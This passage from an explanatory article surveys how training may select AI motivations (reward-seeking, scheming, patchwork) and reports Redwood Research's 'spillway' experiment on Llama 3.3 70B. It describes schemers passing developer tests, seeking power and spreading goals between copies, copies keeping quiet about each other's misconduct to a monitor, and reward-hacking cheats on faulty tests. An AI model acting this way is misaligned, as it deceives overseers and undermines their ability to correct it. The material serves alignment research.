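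The advantage shrinks gradually in the toy model, which is more complicated than these numbers but gives the same pattern. The rarer the thought of reward is at first, the more kinds of task it takes for that thought to win. This is one reason why training on many different tasks, which broke the coin-seeking agent's habit of running right, might make a language model more interested in its grader. The result depends on reward-seeking carrying over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. Mallen has pointed out that narrower motivations might instead make the best strategies easier to find. When the toy model appeared, nobody had measured its quantities in a real training run.

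### Developers select too

Companies test a model before they release it, and may retrain or discard one they don't like. This changes which motivations are most likely to survive. A company could test a model by offering it a high reward for doing something harmful in an isolated setting, and actually giving it the reward if it accepts. Mallen calls this an honest test. A model that cares only about its current reward should accept, even if it knows the company will then try to change it. An influence-seeker or a schemer should refuse, because it wants the company to release it.

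The danger is that developers will remove only the models whose bad motivations are easy to detect. Suppose a company trains many models, of which 80% seek reward and 20% scheme, and its test catches 90% of the reward-seekers but only 10% of the schemers. With these invented numbers, 8 reward-seekers and 18 schemers pass out of every 100 models, so schemers make up 69% of those that pass. A test that makes the models safer on average, by removing most of the bad ones, can therefore leave models that are harder to deal with.

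An honest test may also fail because the model doesn't believe the offer, and training on the results could teach it to be more suspicious. Mallen recommends keeping some good tests out of training. He doubts this is enough, since developers who keep changing the training until a model passes are selecting for models that pass, whatever the reason. Developers may also feel pressure from competitors to release a model whose motivations they already distrust.

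### When an AI thinks about its own motives

Oliver Habryka, who discussed the draft, praised the method but said it leaves out reflection, which he expects to be one of the main influences on what powerful AIs want. A person who notices that she has been working only for praise may decide to stop, though nobody has rewarded her for stopping. An AI might likewise examine the motivations it got from training and reject some of them.

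Mallen has accepted this criticism. He now thinks reflection might be the dominant cause of AI motivations and regrets that the original post didn't make this clearer. He still considers the method useful in the short and medium term because AI systems, when he replied in May 2026, tended to lose coherence over very long stretches of work, with errors building up instead of getting corrected. Once they can reason coherently for longer, he expects them to develop something like a culture, in which they pass motivations on to one another. Much of what people want also comes from culture rather than natural selection.

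*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Redwood Research, 2026) describes how reflection could change an AI that seeks reward. After release, it might realize that nobody is scoring its work any more. Its old aim then gives it no clear direction, and it may start to ask what it should want instead. If even one copy settles on an ambitious long-term goal, it has a reason to spread that goal through shared memory files or messages, since more copies pursuing the goal would help to achieve it. A copy that wants only a high reward for its present task has no such reason. Long-term goals could therefore prevail even if they were rare at first.

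Reflection limits what the selection approach can predict, but the approach is still useful because an AI's conclusions about its motives presumably depend partly on the motives it starts with, which training selects. The predictions are likely to be most reliable for systems that spend little time thinking about themselves and work in situations close to their training, but they become less reliable for the systems whose motivations matter most.

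### How unpredictable is the result?

Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic about prediction. In an online supplement to their book, they imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might like moving its arm smoothly, getting approving looks or seeing bright colours, and it most likely has many such preferences. Its present behaviour reflects a balance between them. If the AI became much smarter or gained more control over its surroundings, the balance would shift, and odd preferences that hardly mattered before could dominate.

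Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with the way people treat reproduction. In an informal poll, they asked whether people would pay a dollar to have one of their chromosomes placed in a million children around the world. A person has 46 chromosomes, so this is genetically equivalent to having about 21,700 children. Nearly 49% of more than 1,500 respondents said no. At a price of $10,000, only 30% said they would accept. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against taking the poll too seriously, since the offer came from a "shady superbeing" and the respondents mostly followed Yudkowsky online. Sperm banks are better evidence, because they let a man have hundreds of children at almost no cost, yet few men are eager to use them.

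Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI will probably act friendly in situations like those it trained in, and Mallen and Shlegeris accept that a patchwork of motivations could do almost anything elsewhere. They disagree about whether training is likely to produce such a patchwork. If tasks are varied and the pressure for reward is strong, the selection approach suggests that training will produce a more unified aim that is easier to describe.

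Behaviour can also be easier to predict than goals. We can expect a schemer to seek power even if we don't know what it ultimately wants, because power helps with almost any long-term goal. Similarly, someone watching a chess master can predict that she will try to keep her queen, even if they don't know which attack she is planning. Such predictions are most useful as warnings, and they don't give developers a way to choose the goal.

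### Where the motivations lead to different behaviour

All three kinds of motivation can earn the same reward in training, so telling them apart requires finding situations in which they would lead to different actions.

| | Nobody is scoring the AI | The grader is wrong | The AI could take power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking reward | It may act as if someone were scoring it, or follow its other motivations | It does what scores well, including cheats it has never tried | It depends on whether force is the surest way to get the reward |
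| Scheming | It works for its long-term goal if it thinks nobody will notice | It scores well to avoid retraining, unless failing serves its goal better | It probably takes it |
| Patchwork | It mostly carries on with its habits | It uses the cheats it has learned in similar tasks | It depends on the particular motivations |

The first column is hard to fill in for an AI that seeks reward. In training, an AI that relaxed whenever it thought it was unobserved would lose points each time it was wrong, so training might favour one that always acts as if a grader were present. But this pressure is weak if the AI is never very sure during training that it is unobserved. After release, an AI that is 95% sure it is unobserved might give its wish for reward little weight and follow whatever else it cares about. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, by researchers involved in the 2026 measurements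 of attention to graders, raises the related worry that a model that has learned to behave well in order to please the grader may have no reason to do so when there is no clear grader.

A wrong grader matters most where work is hard to check. Mallen fears that a reward-seeking AI would produce convincing safety research with serious mistakes, because it tries only to do well in ways that someone might check. Developers can more easily tell whether it has made another AI more capable, since they can run that AI and measure its performance. So a reward-seeking AI could speed up the development of powerful systems more than the work of making them safe. It should also respond quickly to a better grader, because it only has to learn what now earns reward, while a patchwork would have to build new habits.

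As with Cohen's agent, whether a reward-seeking AI would try to take power depends on how far ahead it looks. The danger is greatest if it treats its whole period of use as one task. An AI that cares only about the return for each action would find taking power hardest, since a single action is unlikely to be enough, although it might cooperate with itself across many actions. Mallen expects a vastly superhuman AI of any of these kinds to be dangerous, because force would eventually become more reliable than trusting people to keep rewarding it.

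How copies of an AI treat each other should also depend on what motivates them. If developers use one copy to watch another and reward it for reporting misconduct, a copy that wants reward has good reason to report, while a schemer that shares a long-term goal with the other copy has reason to keep quiet. This difference may not last, since a reward-seeking copy could also keep quiet if the side it expects to win promised it a greater reward.

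A reader of the original post doubted that these distinctions are very useful, since an AI of any of the three kinds might behave well or badly after release. Mallen agreed that this is possible but considers schemers far more dangerous. He thinks an AI that seeks reward will probably behave after release much as it did in training, and that it wants things people can easily give it.

### Giving reward hacking a harmless motive

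If training is likely to produce some unwanted motivation, developers might try to choose which one. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026) proposes that, before reinforcement learning, developers give a model a desire to score well on its current task. If the model then cheats, training should strengthen this desire rather than a desire to deceive or gain power, much as a spillway carries excess water safely past a dam.

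The desire for a high score has a maximum that developers can easily provide. During training, the model's score is its reward, so a cheat that earns 1 is more attractive than an honest failure that earns 0. After release, developers tell the model that it will get a score of 1 whatever it does, as long as it behaves safely. Cheating then earns no more than honest work, so the model's other motivations can determine which it does. Redwood Research compares the desire to hunger, which stops affecting what people do once they have eaten. For this to work, the model must believe what developers tell it about its score, and its desire must not expand to include future scores.

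The proposal depends on several predictions that the selection approach makes plausible but doesn't guarantee. Training has to strengthen the motive that is most prominent when the model cheats. A wish for a high score must not replace the good motivations, even though that wish alone would be enough to earn the maximum reward. The model must also cheat because of that wish. If it has instead learned a fixed trick, such as ending a program early so that the tests don't catch its mistakes, it may keep using the trick however fully the wish is satisfied.

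*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* (2026) reports a first test on Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. The researchers trained it on documents about PRISM-4, a fictional AI with the kind of motivation they wanted. They then gave it 200 examples in which PRISM-4 still wants a higher score, reasons about that desire and decides to cheat. Next, they trained the model with reinforcement learning on 93 programming problems, each with one faulty test, so that a correct program earned nothing. In the prompt, they told the model that its desire for a higher score was unsatisfied. Finally, they gave it new problems and told it that its score was already at the maximum.

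| Method | Cheating on new problems |
|---|---|
| Documents and examples, with the desire satisfied | About 10% |
| Documents without the 200 examples | About 100% |
| Best general instruction that allowed cheating in training | About 50% |
| Instruction that named the exact cheat | About 0% |

The last two rows are forms of inoculation prompting. The researchers admit that the comparison is unfair to these methods, because their models received no documents or examples beforehand. The instruction that named the cheat worked best, but developers who know exactly how a model will cheat could often penalize the cheat instead.

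The 200 examples may explain much of the success. They showed the same kind of cheat that reinforcement learning later rewarded, which developers wouldn't usually know in advance. After seeing them, the model already cheated about 40% of the time when its desire was unsatisfied and almost never when it was satisfied. Reinforcement learning therefore had less to teach the model, which may be why it disturbed the model's behaviour less. A few of the 95 training runs don't fit this explanation. One reader asked for a test of the examples without the documents, which would show whether the story about PRISM-4 contributed anything.

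The model also failed to learn the intended motive properly. When its desire was unsatisfied, it cheated even on easy problems with correct tests, where honest work would have earned the same score. Every example had shown PRISM-4 cheating. The problems in the reinforcement learning were all faulty, so the model gained no useful skill from them, and the experiment couldn't show whether a satisfied model would still work hard. Redwood Research worries that it might not, if it has learned to use its abilities mainly to score well.
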